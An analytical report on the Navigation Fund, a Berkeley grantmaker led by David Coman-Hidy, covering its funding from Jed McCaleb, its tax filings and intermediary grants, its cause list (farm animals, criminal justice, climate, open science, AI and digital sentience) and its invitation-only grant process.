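# David Coman-Hidy on the Navigation Fund's causes and its way of making grants

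## David Coman-Hidy and the Navigation Fund

The Navigation Fund is a grantmaker in Berkeley, California, that funds work on climate change, farm animal welfare, criminal justice and a few other causes. It opened in 2023 with about $1.3 billion that traces back to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Its first president, David Coman-Hidy, had until then campaigned for farm animals. He came from the part of the animal movement closest to effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good.

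Coman-Hidy has said little in public about how the fund chooses its grants. Most of the evidence comes from the fund's website and from its tax filings, which need careful reading.

### From campaigns to grants

For more than a decade, Coman-Hidy led The Humane League, an American animal advocacy group that became known for its corporate campaigns. In these campaigns, the group asks a company that buys animal products in bulk, such as a caterer or restaurant chain, to make a specific change, such as ending its purchases of eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If private talks fail, the group uses public protests and online pressure until the company signs a pledge. It then has to hold the company to the deadline, because the pledge doesn't help hens until the company stops buying those eggs.

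In 2016 The Humane League started the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that runs campaigns of this kind in many countries. That year the League also got United Egg Producers, the trade group for most American egg production, to promise to stop killing male chicks at hatching by 2020, provided that a workable technology reached the market. The killing continued after that date. Anyone who had run such campaigns knew that a small group could win large concessions from an industry, but that a signed promise might not be kept.

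Coman-Hidy also worked at Sharpen Strategy, which advised animal advocacy groups, and was a fund manager at the EA Animal Welfare Fund. That fund pools money from donors who want specialists to choose the charities. Its managers review applications and decide which to fund, so he had experience choosing grants before he worked with the Navigation Fund's billion-dollar endowment.

### McCaleb's money

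McCaleb built Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and later co-founded the cryptocurrency ventures Ripple and Stellar. He also backs the Astera Institute, a research organisation that has taken over the Navigation Fund's open science work.

The Navigation Fund's legal entity dates from 2022 and was once named the Further Future Foundation, according to Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, a profile compiled from tax records. Tax records now list it as the Navigation Charitable Fund. Holdings' *Navigation Charitable Fund*, another such profile, dates its tax exemption to March 2023. The fund launched that November, according to EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund*, a short reference entry on effective altruism's main discussion site. It had three employees in 2023.

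Nearly all of the Navigation Fund's money came from a single contribution of $1.309 billion in 2023. Cause IQ lists the giver as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that holds accounts for wealthy donors and pays out grants on their advice. That entry does not mention McCaleb, but the EA Forum lists him as the funder, so he had probably already given the money to the community foundation and then recommended moving it.

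Sources disagree on whether the fund is a private foundation or a public charity. EA Forum calls it a private foundation. Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, a profile for people seeking grants, says that it files Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, but leaves blank the payout figures that a private foundation has to report. Cause IQ lists an ordinary Form 990, and Holdings classes the fund as a public charity. The fund seems more likely to be a public charity. American law requires private foundations, but not public charities, to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year. Five percent of the fund's assets would be about $64 million, and it granted a little over half of that in 2024.

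### Who runs it

The 2024 filing, as Grantable reproduces it, lists Seemay Chou as board chair, with Jeff Gramm and Jen Pahlka as members. Randall O'Reilly left the board in July of that year. Chou is a biochemist who co-founded the research company Arcadia Science, Pahlka founded the civic technology group Code for America, and O'Reilly is a computational neuroscientist. None of them worked more than an hour and a half a week for the fund. McCaleb is not listed, so he held no formal seat, but this doesn't show how much influence he has in practice.

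A small paid staff did the daily work. Coman-Hidy was president and Andrea Gunn was executive vice president, both full time. Under them, each program officer set strategy and selected grants for one cause. Erin Keith covered criminal justice, Jesse Marks covered farm animal welfare and Karthik Ram covered open science. By 2026, Liam St Louis was the program officer for climate, according to Grantable's *Climate Change Grants*.

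According to The Org's *Karthik Ram*, Ram co-founded rOpenSci, a project supporting open and reproducible research, and directed it until March 2024, then joined the fund the following month. He had also worked since 2011 as a research data scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The fund hired someone who had spent years building the kind of project he would now fund, much as it had hired a campaigner to be president. Its home page, *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*, in a copy from February 2026, describes the grantmaking as "led by practitioners with clear, experience-driven views on how change happens".

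### How much it gives

Published figures for the fund's giving range from $20 million to $100 million, mostly because they cover different years and scopes.

The $20 million figure comes from an EA Forum entry, which gives it as the yearly target for the whole fund. The entry is based on a 2023 post by Vincent Weisser with "$20M annually for AI safety" in its title. So the figure probably began as a plan for AI safety alone and was then applied to all the fund's causes in the entry.

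According to Grantable, the Navigation Fund made nine grants totaling $35.1 million in 2024, up from two grants totaling about $4.1 million the year before. Its total expenses were $39.3 million, so about $4.2 million went to salaries and other costs.

The Navigation Fund puts its giving at "over $60 million annually" on its February 2026 home page. That would be about 70 percent more than in 2024, which is believable given that the fund was still hiring program officers that spring. The figure could be checked against the 2025 tax return. The same page also advertises advice to outside donors, pooled funds and regranting, in which one donor's money goes to another grantmaker who chooses the final recipients. The page does not specify whether the $60 million is all McCaleb's money or includes money from outside donors.

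The remaining figure, $100 million, comes from the description of a 2025 podcast interview. It would be higher than every other figure if it were a yearly sum, but it is close to the combined total of $99 million for 2023 ($4.1 million), 2024 ($35.1 million) and 2025 ($60 million). The match may be a coincidence, and an interview recorded during 2025 would have had to count money not yet paid out.

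The endowment can easily cover all of these sums. In 2024 the fund spent about twice its investment income of $19 million, and its assets shrank by only 1.4 percent, to $1.289 billion. It could spend $60 million a year for about twenty years even if it earned nothing.

### Where the 2024 money went

Nine grants is a strikingly low count for a fund with several programs and full-time staff in each. The list explains it.

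| Recipient | Amount in 2024 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Charitable | $15.38 million (inferred) | not shown |
| Humane America Animal Foundation | $14.24 million | general support |
| New York University | $5 million | new program area |
| VSV Leadership | $300,000 | prototype development |
| Fideus Labs | $70,000 | open science project |
| Liana Paris Consulting | $51,000 | movement support |
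| Fortier Public Relations | $47,000 | logistics for a digital sentience project |

Digital sentience is the possibility that AI systems are conscious or have experiences that matter morally. Grantable is the source for the smaller entries, the New York University grant and the size of the largest grant. The two grants missing from the table were very small; the smallest of the nine was $6,500.

The largest grant of 2024, $15.38 million, almost certainly went to Vanguard Charitable. Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, another profile built on tax data, lists $17.1 million to Vanguard Charitable over two years. Cause IQ records $1.75 million to Vanguard Charitable in 2023, and subtracting it leaves almost exactly the amount of the largest 2024 grant. Grantable also places 44 percent of the year's dollars in Rhode Island and names the city of Warwick, where Vanguard Charitable has its mailing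 address. The $15.38 million grant is 44 percent of the year's total.

Vanguard Charitable sponsors donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the sponsor, which becomes its legal owner, and the donor later recommends charities to receive it. The sponsor publishes its grants in one enormous list that does not link payments to the accounts they came from, so tax filings cannot be used to trace the largest grant of 2024 beyond the sponsor.

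The second-largest grant also went to an organization that passes money on, Humane America Animal Foundation, which once ran the pet-adoption site Adopt-a-Pet.com. Charity Navigator's *Humane America Animal Foundation* lists its main program now as Food System Innovations, which works for a more humane and sustainable food system. According to Kindora's *Humane America Animal Foundation*, it also advises donors and acts as a fiscal sponsor, which means it takes in money for projects with no charitable status of their own. The Navigation Fund provided about 85 percent by value of the grants to the foundation that Grantable's *Humane America Animal Foundation* records for 2024. Together the two intermediaries received about 84 percent of the money the fund granted that year.

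The 2023 figures illustrate the arrangement. Cause IQ lists only two recipients for that year, Food System Innovations with $2.375 million and Vanguard Charitable with $1.75 million. But in the same profile, the fund says it made grants to 36 nonprofits: $375,000 to five in climate, $2 million to seventeen in farm animal welfare and $1.6 million to fourteen in criminal justice. The climate and animal welfare sums add up to exactly what Food System Innovations received. The grant to Vanguard Charitable was labeled "Criminal Justice Reform" and was slightly larger than the criminal justice total.

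It looks as if the fund made two large grants to intermediaries, which made the smaller grants, and counted the final recipients as its own. With only three employees, it had an obvious reason to use another organisation's administrative staff. If the fund's staff picked the 36 groups, the intermediaries only passed the money on. If Food System Innovations picked them, this was regranting, and people outside the fund made some of the judgments. The filing's wording ("we provided") suggests that the fund's staff did the picking, but doesn't settle the matter. Either way, the nine grants of 2024 probably represent a much larger number of decisions, which nobody can reconstruct from the fund's return alone.

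Two payments show why the missing names matter. Grantable records that Vanguard Charitable gave Humane America Animal Foundation $715,000 in 2024, which could have come from the Navigation Fund's account or from any of the sponsor's other clients. Kindora lists a $755,000 grant that year from the foundation to The Humane League, Coman-Hidy's former employer, partly for the Open Wing Alliance. The foundation had other donors and the sum is small compared with what it took in, so this does not prove that Navigation Fund money paid for the grant, let alone that Coman-Hidy was involved.

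These profiles are all second-hand extracts, and they contain errors. Grantable states that none of the fund's grants with a stated purpose was for general support, but it also labels the $14.24 million grant as general support. The amounts are more reliable than the labels, since they agree across the profiles when each year is compared separately.

### His position now, and his own words

The tax data list Coman-Hidy as president in 2023 and 2024. Cause IQ reports his 2023 pay as $80,062, which suggests he started late that year, and Grantable reports $360,904 for 2024.

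Coman-Hidy can safely be described as the Navigation Fund's first president, but it is uncertain whether he still holds the post. In the summer of 2026, the director of an animal charity announced a plan to leave and found a new organisation, and someone replied online that Coman-Hidy seemed to have made a similar change. This is weak evidence, because the commenter hedged, gave no date and named no new organisation, and the remark would fit his earlier move from The Humane League nearly as well. Neither he nor the fund appears to have announced his departure.

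The place to hear Coman-Hidy discuss the fund at any length is his 2025 interview with *The Business of Giving*, a podcast about philanthropy. His interviews from the Humane League years are about campaigning and predate the fund. The fund's web pages are unsigned and use "we". The general grants page, which Granted AI's *Navigation Fund* reproduces, refers readers to separate program pages for the strategy in each cause. Program officers set those strategies, so a sentence about carbon removal on the climate page is more likely to reflect Liam St Louis's judgment than Coman-Hidy's, though as president, he presumably had to agree to it.

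## How the causes were chosen and how the list changed

When the Navigation Fund opened in late 2023, its website listed five causes: Safe AI, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science and climate change. The only reason given there for choosing them was that they were "a few key areas where additional resources will provide outsized impact". By early 2026, only three of the five remained.

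The word "additional" matters because an important cause can still be a poor use of the next dollar if other donors have already funded the best projects. By using this criterion, the fund assumes that good work in these areas goes unfunded. It also assumes that change is possible, since a field may be short of money because nothing tried there has worked. To tell neglected opportunities from hopeless ones, the fund hires practitioners and trusts their judgment.

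On its later grants page, which Granted AI reproduces, the fund is stricter about money, favoring ambitious ideas "that would be severely limited without our involvement". This rule is useful for picking grants but weak for picking causes, because nearly every cause, however well funded, includes some work that other funders ignore. Effective altruists who compare causes usually also ask about scale, or how much good solving the whole problem would do. The fund's wording leaves scale out, unless "outsized" covers it.

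### Who picked the five

Neither Coman-Hidy nor McCaleb appears to have explained in writing why the fund chose these five causes. The fund doesn't seem to have published any comparison of these causes with each other or with ones it passed over.

The nearest thing to an explanation is a letter that McCaleb and Seemay Chou, the fund's board chair, wrote for the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very wealthy people to give away most of their money. In *Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to work on problems stuck in gaps "between market and government, between consensus and heresy". The letter names no causes and came about two years after the fund announced its list. Research on the inner lives of computers might count as heresy. Criminal justice reform is harder to place in one of these gaps, since it already had many established donors.

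McCaleb and Chou gave a more concrete reason for the Astera Institute's two areas, intelligence and the life sciences. In *Sharpening Astera's focus* (2026), they said they had chosen them partly "because we personally know them well". McCaleb is an engineer and Chou is a biologist. Familiarity could also explain why AI and open science were on the fund's first list, and Coman-Hidy's career could explain why farm animals were. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain criminal justice or climate.

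The program officers did not choose the causes. At launch the fund was advertising for officers in climate, criminal justice, open science and Safe AI, so it had settled on those areas before it had anyone to run them. It was not then advertising for an officer in farm animal welfare, the field Coman-Hidy knew. Jesse Marks took that job in May 2024, after the fund had supported seventeen animal groups.

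*Strategic Cause Selection*, an early post from the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said that at most big foundations the donor or president picks causes "from the heart", with no systematic review, and staff work out a strategy afterwards. The Navigation Fund seems to have done much the same. Its founders may have compared causes in private, but outsiders can only test the criterion one program at a time.

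### Farm animals

Farm animal welfare has the best claim to be short of money. Founders Pledge's *Animal Welfare Index* says the cause received 0.03 percent of US philanthropic funding in 2017. Americans gave a little over $400 billion that year, so that is roughly $120 million. The figure is old, and Founders Pledge uses it to attract donations to the cause, but Coefficient Giving's *Farm Animal Welfare* also describes many promising ways to help farm animals as underfunded.

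Grantable's *Farm Animal Welfare Grants* reports that the program's long-term aim is to replace industrial animal farming with a food system that does not rely on animals. Some of its money goes to changing institutions directly, for example by changing a food company's policies or a country's laws. The rest of the strategy is to build "movement power," which means recruiting people to put pressure on decision-makers, shaping how the public talks about farm animals, and gaining influence in elections and legislatures. The fund is especially interested in students and in people who already have political or cultural influence.

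It does not fund farm sanctuaries, other direct care, or efforts to change individual diets. For now it also gives low priority to plant-based food in institutions, programs that incubate new projects, and alternative proteins. Giving alternative proteins low priority seems at odds with the long-term aim, since people will need something else to eat. The reason may be that alternative proteins have other backers. Founders Pledge notes that companies making them have raised billions of dollars from investors.

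Marks gave his own account in a December 2024 podcast interview, How I Learned to Love Shrimp's *Jesse Marks on becoming a major grant maker, The Navigation Fund*. He did not think the excluded projects were bad, called some of them "awesome", and said the list might change with the budget. He had looked at what other funders were doing and tried not to copy them, which led him to turn down work he admired. He found one gap among mid-sized groups, which had outgrown small grants but could not yet absorb a gift of several million dollars. Another was patient funding. A corporate campaign might win a policy decision in two to six months, but Marks had worked on legislative campaigns that took ten years or more, and the fund's donors were willing to wait.

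Marks said he gave "relatively high" weight to tractability, the chance that money will produce change. In the first round of grants this favored Europe, where he thought reform could spread through trade and the purchasing of multinational food companies. He was less sure about countries where most food moves through informal markets, which he guessed handle 80 percent of food in Mexico. If campaigners there won over companies selling half of the remaining food, they would reach only a tenth of the total. He planned to put money into regions like these to find out what works, partly because so many animals live there.

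Marks came to the job with fifteen years of campaigning experience. In 2011 he worked at Animals Australia, which ran a campaign against live animal exports that brought thousands of people to protests and jammed the agriculture department's phone line. The staff sometimes tried to control the message, but Marks later decided that they should have done more to nurture the public's energy, which produced new groups and leaders. The fund's interest in "people power" closely fits that lesson, which a donor reading reports would probably have missed. But outsiders can't easily check such judgments, and Marks himself said the movement needed better ways to measure its progress.

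### Criminal justice

The fund began with "criminal justice reform" and now calls the program "Transforming Criminal Justice". In the 2023 text, the goal was a fairer and safer society, while the current program aims to end mass incarceration in the United States.

The fund describes its method as a portfolio approach, which means that it backs several kinds of work at once. Grantable's *Transforming Criminal Justice Grants* lists four:

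- alternatives to police and prison, such as community violence intervention and crisis teams without police
- changes inside the system, including training for public defenders, and lawsuits that hold officials to account
- campaigns that improve life for people caught up in the system, shrink it, or win over unlikely allies
- journalism and public communication about solutions other than prison

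One argument for funding these together is that a legislature is unlikely to close prisons unless something else can deal with violence, and voters are unlikely to accept closures if every crime brings sensational coverage. But a portfolio this broad gives a program officer few grounds for rejecting a proposal. The program favors community-led projects that keep people out of the system, yet it has no list of exclusions like the one for farm animals.

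The evidence of neglect is also thin. The program's guidelines cite annual spending of about $445 billion on the American carceral system, which shows how big the problem is but not whether reformers are short of money. The size of the early grants is better evidence. In 2023 the fund gave fourteen groups $1.6 million for criminal justice, an average of about $114,000 each, which can matter a lot to a small organization. So individual grants may well have filled gaps, even if the cause as a whole was not neglected.

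### Climate

Climate change is an awkward choice for a funder that looks for neglected causes, because governments, investors and large foundations already spend heavily on it. The fund therefore looks for neglected areas within climate work.

According to Grantable, one part of the program guards against threats that could derail the shift away from fossil fuels. It supports work on superpollutants such as methane, which trap far more heat per ton than carbon dioxide, and on durable carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it for a very long time. It also covers the political danger that a run of disasters, a refugee crisis, or polarization over climate policy could use up the money and will that governments need to cut emissions.

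The more controversial part concerns "emergency climate interventions". One of these, sunlight reflection, would cool the planet by sending slightly more sunlight back into space, for example by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere. Other researchers are looking for ways to stabilize Antarctic glaciers or sea ice. The fund supports research and public discussion, with an emphasis on experts in the Global South. It will not pay for deployment or advocacy of it.

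The usual argument for such research is that a desperate government may one day try sunlight reflection, and it would be better to know the effects beforehand. Critics reply that the research makes deployment more likely and gives polluters an excuse to delay. The fund's exclusion deals with only part of this objection, because the fund can refuse to pay advocates but can't control what others do with the findings.

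The fund seems to have chosen climate as a cause before it began this search for neglected work. In its 2023 filing, as Cause IQ reproduces it, the fund described its five climate grants as support for renewable energy projects, policy advocacy and research, a fairly conventional mix.

### Open science

Open science means making research papers, data and software free for anyone to read and reuse. The case for funding it is that if results circulate sooner and more widely, all the other money spent on research achieves more.

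Little of the fund's spending on this cause is visible. The only 2024 grant labeled as open science was $70,000 to Fideus Labs, less than half of what the fund paid its open science officer, Karthik Ram, that year. More may have gone through Vanguard Charitable, which received the year's largest grant.

The program has since closed, but part of it remains as a condition on the fund's other grants. According to Grantable's *Open Science Grants*, the fund expects the researchers it supports to share findings as soon as they are ready, without waiting for a journal. They also have to use licenses that allow reuse and deposit their work somewhere that gives it a permanent identifier. The rule costs the fund almost nothing and applies to research in every program, including the climate work. It is a greater burden on researchers, especially younger ones whose careers depend on journal articles.

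### From Safe AI to digital sentience

The fund was tentative about AI from the start. In 2023 it wrote that it "will explore opportunities to promote altruistic and beneficial outcomes from AI", while it described its work on the other four causes in the present tense. But the launch post cited by EA Forum advertised for a program officer who would distribute $20 million a year for AI safety, with pay starting at $200,000.

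There is no sign that this program ever started. The fund reported no AI grants for 2023. The staff list from its 2024 return, which Grantable reproduces, includes no program officer for AI. It includes none for climate either, so the list doesn't prove that the AI post stayed empty.

The AI money that outsiders can trace went to a different question, the minds and moral status of animals and AI systems. In May 2024 the fund gave $5 million to New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which studies it. Another funder, Polaris Ventures, added $1 million, and the program became a permanent center, according to *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*. An endowment stays invested while the recipient spends the returns. At 4 or 5 percent a year, the fund's share would provide $200,000 to $250,000 annually. The gift made up 14 percent of the fund's giving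 in 2024 and more than 90 percent of what it gave outside its two big intermediaries.

Some of this money supported work outside AI. The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's 2024 projects included comparisons of welfare between species and legal personhood for nonhumans, so the gift also supported Coman-Hidy's old cause through more academic work. On its tax return, the fund gave the grant's purpose as "new program area", which suggests that it filed the grant under neither Safe AI nor farm animals.

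AI safety, in the usual sense, aims to protect people from AI systems that escape human control and from people who use AI to do harm. It would matter even if no machine ever felt anything. Digital sentience research aims to protect AI systems themselves, if they turn out to have interests. The two aims can conflict. Developers keep control of a model partly by testing it under false pretenses, retraining it and shutting it down, and they might hesitate to do these things to a being that could suffer.

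The causes can also overlap. In 2025 the fund joined two other funders in offering research fellowships on digital sentience. The funders said in Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* that ideal applicants would understand how the subject interacts with existential risk from AI. One suggested topic was whether AI models can reliably report on their own internal states, which would help with work on both digital sentience and AI risk. The fellowships, though, were for research on the possible minds and moral status of AI systems and on how society should treat them.

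None of the Navigation Fund's identifiable grants went to protecting people from AI, though some of the money that passed through Vanguard Charitable could have. Granted AI lists the fund under "AI Safety and Governance" and says the fund supports technical safety research. Granted AI seems to have made up that heading, since the fund's own text on the same page mentions no such program.

The fund has not explained the change. One possible reason, given its criterion, is that AI safety already had large donors in 2023 and digital sentience had very few. It was less clear whether money could achieve much in digital sentience. *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, the 2025 announcement of the funding, says that its author believed until recently that there was little to do beyond philosophy of mind and some ethics, and doubted that these would make much progress. By 2025 the author saw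 practical work that people could take on. But the Navigation Fund had made its $5 million gift a year earlier, to a center in which philosophy plays a large part.

### The moves to Astera

Open science and digital sentience both moved to the Astera Institute, but neither move has a published date. An earlier, undated copy of The Navigation Fund's home page lists open science beside the three remaining causes but no longer lists AI. Open science was also gone from the page by February 2026, less than two years after Ram started work. The digital sentience program moved sometime after the 2025 fellowship call.

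The stated reasons explain very little. Longview Philanthropy notes that the fund transferred its digital sentience work to Astera "to continue its development". The fund thanked its open science grantees and directed readers to Astera for news.

Astera's own plans suggest a fuller explanation. McCaleb and Chou argued in February 2026 that the best way to change scientific practice is to test new methods alongside active research, and they placed open science experiments within Astera's life sciences work. They also wanted to hire people, run competitions and make for-profit investments as well as give grants. Digital sentience is also related to Astera's work on neuroscience. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on that field, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. But McCaleb and Chou did not mention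 digital sentience in their plan, so it is unclear how much of the digital sentience program continues. Astera also hopes to find new routes to general AI, so it may be trying to build the kind of system whose welfare the program was set up to study.

The same people remain in charge. Chou chairs the Navigation Fund's board and is president of Astera's foundation, and McCaleb heads Astera's neuroscience and AI divisions. They seem to have moved the technical causes to the organization where they work and left the fund with causes that depend more on campaigners and lawyers. This is odd because, according to Cause IQ, the fund's founding contribution was labeled "Sciences".

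The fund has also added nuclear safety, through a partnership with Longview Philanthropy. The cause appears on the later grants page but not on the February 2026 home page, so the fund may have added it after that date. The fund gives no reason for the choice, but it is easy to argue that the field is neglected. The MacArthur Foundation was the field's largest donor until it left in 2020, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* reports that other funders never fully replaced its money.

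## Speed, risk and grants by invitation

The Navigation Fund normally considers proposals only from organizations it has approached. It defends this policy as a way to save applicants' time, and it also describes itself as quick to act and willing to take risks. These aims can conflict, because a program officer can move fast with groups they already know, but some of the riskiest and most neglected ideas will come from people they have never met.

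### Speed

Coman-Hidy presents the fund as faster than traditional foundations, and some of its procedures could save time. Grantable reports that invited groups in the farm animal program fill in a short questionnaire and can send existing documents, such as an annual report, if they answer the questions. The fund also makes multi-year grants, which spare charities from reapplying every year, and unrestricted grants, which let them move money between projects without asking permission.

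The climate and criminal justice programs make grants all year round. The stated aim in climate is to let organizations get money when they need it. The farm animal welfare program has three cycles a year, the first starting in March, and makes most of its grants in the second and third quarters. A group that runs short of money in January would need an exception, which the program occasionally makes for time-sensitive proposals.

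Jesse Marks, the farm animal program officer, said on *How I Learned to Love Shrimp* that he tries to consider similar projects at the same time so he can think about them as a whole. That probably leads to better choices, but the first group ready has to wait for the others. He managed only one cycle in 2024 and planned three for 2025.

His main constraint was his own time. At a conference a month into the job, he met about 40 people in four days and turned down at least as many. He later found he was spending hours telling people he would talk to them later, when he could have been writing up grants. He supposed that at an established foundation perhaps 80 percent of grantees are seeking renewals, which need a check on progress but not a full screening. The Navigation Fund had to fully screen nearly everyone.

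Neither the fund nor its grantees seem to have published how long a grant takes from first conversation to payment, so the claim that the fund is faster than other foundations is hard to test. Its early grants are some evidence for the claim. The fund supported 36 nonprofits in 2023, the year it launched, and made its gift to New York University the following May. This is quick for a new organization, but the 2023 grants came to only 0.3 percent of the money it had received, and intermediaries probably did much of the paperwork.

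Funders can also lose time before anyone applies. Cari Tuna, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that her organization identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more research. The Navigation Fund seems to have spent much less time on this stage, since it picked five causes without publishing any comparison of them. It may have gained years, but with less assurance that it had picked the right ones.

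### Risk

The fund says on its grants page, as reproduced by Granted AI, that it has "a large appetite for well-planned risk" and values what it learns from ventures that fail. On its home page, it promises "high-risk, high-reward projects in underfunded areas".

The usual argument for such a policy is that risky grants can do more good on average. In an invented example, a $1 million grant has a one in ten chance of doing $30 million worth of good and otherwise achieves nothing. On average it does $3 million worth of good, more than a safe grant certain to do $2 million worth. But nine out of ten such grants would fail, and the funder would need to make many of them before it could count on a success.

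The fund prefers ideas that depend on its money, which fits this reasoning because cautious donors leave risky projects unfunded. But this also puts some of the risk on grantees, who may have no other source of money if the fund loses interest. African Collaborative funds African-led organizations, and its *Lessons Learned From Our Open Application System* blames shifts in funders' priorities for the severe shortages of money that most of these organizations go through. When the Navigation Fund closed its open science program, it still provided for questions about ongoing grants, but anyone hoping for a renewal had to look elsewhere.

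Marks gave an example of what "well-planned" might mean. He and another funder were paying for meetings of animal advocates in Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, although no group had asked for the money. He saw a risk that the advocates might all converge on the same strategy and neglect others worth trying, or that people with very different views might leave on worse terms. He thought neither risk was large enough to rule the idea out. The funders kept each meeting to a single country to make advocates less likely to copy tactics suited to another culture.

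He was cautious about regions but willing to take risks on new kinds of work, and had given first grants to some fairly new projects. This policy is still more cautious than the home page suggests, because a new tactic in Europe can fail without wasting much of the budget.

The endowment for New York University carries a different kind of risk. The field is young and the work may lead nowhere. Because the fund will never have to decide whether to renew the grant, it has given up the usual occasion for asking whether a grant has worked.

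The fund does not appear to have publicly called any of its grants unsuccessful. It is still young, and some of its grants will take a decade to judge. Discretion also makes sense in animal campaigns because, as one of the podcast's hosts pointed out to Marks, the industry will hear if advocates publicly admit that a campaign is struggling. Marks agreed that people should share such problems in person, among those who trust each other. He wanted grantees to tell him about their problems, and said that as a manager he had worried most about staff who told him everything was perfect.

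That reason is much weaker for open science, where no industry is waiting to exploit a failed software project and the fund asks researchers to publish their findings promptly. If the fund has learned anything from failed grants in that program, it could share it with little risk of harm. Until it does, outsiders can see that the fund is willing to support unusual work, but not how it responds when that work fails.

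### What an open call costs

An open call is a funding round that anyone eligible can apply to. The fund avoids them by default because, it says, they lead to "hundreds – or even thousands – of wasted application hours" for groups it cannot support.

This estimate is easy to believe. Before it took its present name in 2025, the African Collaborative received 849 applications to an open call and made ten grants. A call in a technical field had better odds, but most applications were still unsuccessful. ARIA's *AI Scientist* (2026), a page from a British government research agency, reports 245 applications for work on AI systems that plan and carry out experiments. The agency funded twelve projects.

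Neither funder gives the time that applicants spent, so the hours in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed hours per application | Hours lost by 839 African Collaborative applicants | Hours lost by 233 ARIA applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,678 | 466 |
| 10 | 8,390 | 2,330 |
| 20 | 16,780 | 4,660 |

At ten hours per application, the African Collaborative's unsuccessful applicants together lost about four years of one person's full-time work, or 839 hours for every grant made. Many were small charities that could have spent the time on their programs.

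But the total depends heavily on the length of the application, which the funder decides. If all 849 groups had spent fifteen minutes on a first form, and the funder had then asked the best thirty for a ten-hour proposal, applicants would have spent about 510 hours in total instead of 8,490. The Navigation Fund already uses a short questionnaire and accepts existing documents, so an open call run the same way would waste less time than the fund's argument implies.

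The funder's own time is harder to save. Someone who spent half an hour on each of 849 applications would need more than ten weeks to read them all. The fund says it uses invitations to save applicants' time, but saving its own may be the stronger reason, since it has only one program officer per cause and one of them is already behind on his email.

Applicants also spend time seeking invitations, but no one counts it. The farm animal program suggests that groups ask to meet Marks at conferences. A charity that sends someone abroad for three days for a possible half-hour conversation spends more than it would on most application forms, and one that can't afford the trip misses the chance.

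### Who gets invited

The main complaint against invitation-only grants is that they often leave out groups led by and serving marginalized communities, because these groups are the least likely to know funders. Vu Le, who writes about charities and their funders, makes this argument in Nonprofit AF's *Let's talk about invitation-only grants. Actually, let's not*. Le considers some invitation-only grants reasonable. A funder that wants to respond to attacks on trans people, for example, could invite only trans-led groups. Le advises funders to check whether their invitations go to the communities most affected by injustice or just to "organizations you know and have good relationships with".

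Le thinks the whole argument is a distraction, since most foundations give away only 5 or 6 percent of their endowments a year, and groups would have less to fight over if foundations gave more. The Navigation Fund gives away an even smaller share. Its 2024 grants were about 2.7 percent of its assets, and the $60 million a year it now reports would be about 4.7 percent. But it already does several things Le asks of funders, such as making multi-year unrestricted grants and accepting documents a charity has already written.

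Supporters of open calls also argue that they lead to better grants. The DIV Fund, which looks for cheap and effective ways to help people in poor countries, was part of the US government's aid agency until the Trump administration cut it in 2025. It reopened in 2026 as an independent nonprofit. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune, it is devoted to open calls because they generate many new ideas. Cecilia Conrad, whose organization Lever for Change runs large philanthropic competitions, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that an open call turns up promising ideas besides the winner, including some she would not have thought of.

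The DIV Fund also manages the risk of backing strangers by making grants in stages. Its *What We Fund* describes three stages, designed to match the funding to the risk. A funder that works this way can try out an unfamiliar group with a modest sum and commit more as evidence comes in. But when it had to start quickly, the DIV Fund too relied on groups it knew, setting aside $20 million of its first $48 million for former recipients.

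Open calls can also correct a funder's assumptions about its field, which is less likely to happen when the funder hears only from groups it invites. The African Collaborative required applicants to have existed for at least three years because it assumed that young organizations most needed its money. Applicants met this requirement more easily than any other. Many were five, ten or fifteen years old and had stayed small because nobody would fund their growth, and the funder began to rethink its preference for start-ups. ARIA raised its budget for AI scientists from £3 million to £6 million, partly because so many people had applied.

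The objection is especially strong against the Navigation Fund because the fund says it supports "opportunities others often overlook". Donors can overlook a project because they know about it and think it too risky, and experienced program officers are well placed to find such projects. Donors can also overlook a project because nobody in their circles has heard of it, and program officers from the same circles may miss it too.

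### The "Introduce Yourself" form

The fund admits that there are gaps in its knowledge, so it invites groups to introduce themselves through a form on its program pages. In the farm animal program, this takes a few minutes. A group provides a mission statement, a paragraph or two about its work, and any existing documents it wants to attach. It needs to do this only once unless something important changes.

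Some invitation-only funders offer less. The Henry Smith Foundation, a British grantmaker, finds partners for its *Opportunity Fund* through networking, research and experience, and asks groups not to contact it about applying. The Navigation Fund at least gives groups it doesn't know a way to be noticed, and its form wastes almost no time.

Filling in the form does not guarantee a group a decision. The farm animal program reviews forms once a quarter, and a promising group may hear back within days, months or years. The climate program keeps submissions on file but does not reply to all of them. Marks admitted in late 2024 that he was "not particularly responsive" to the forms, though he meant to answer everyone eventually. A group may never learn whether anyone considered its work, whereas unsuccessful applicants to an open call usually find out and can make other plans.

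So the form does well at reducing the work of applying, but it only partly reduces the advantage of being known. A group that uses the form has to wait for Marks to ask questions that it could answer on the spot if it met him at a conference. The fund could show that the form works by publishing how many groups have used it and how many of those later received grants. If even a tenth of new grantees had first reached the fund through the form, the complaint about closed circles would be much weaker.

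### When the fund opened the door

The fund usually makes grants by invitation, but it has made exceptions. In 2025 it asked researchers anywhere in the world to propose uses of AI for open science. A Research Connect listing gives a closing date of July 15 and a maximum of $500,000, about seven times the one open science grant visible in the fund's 2024 tax return. The fund wanted practical tools, such as ones that help scientists find and reuse data or that support peer review. Applicants had to make their work openly available and show that a specific group of scientists was ready to use it.

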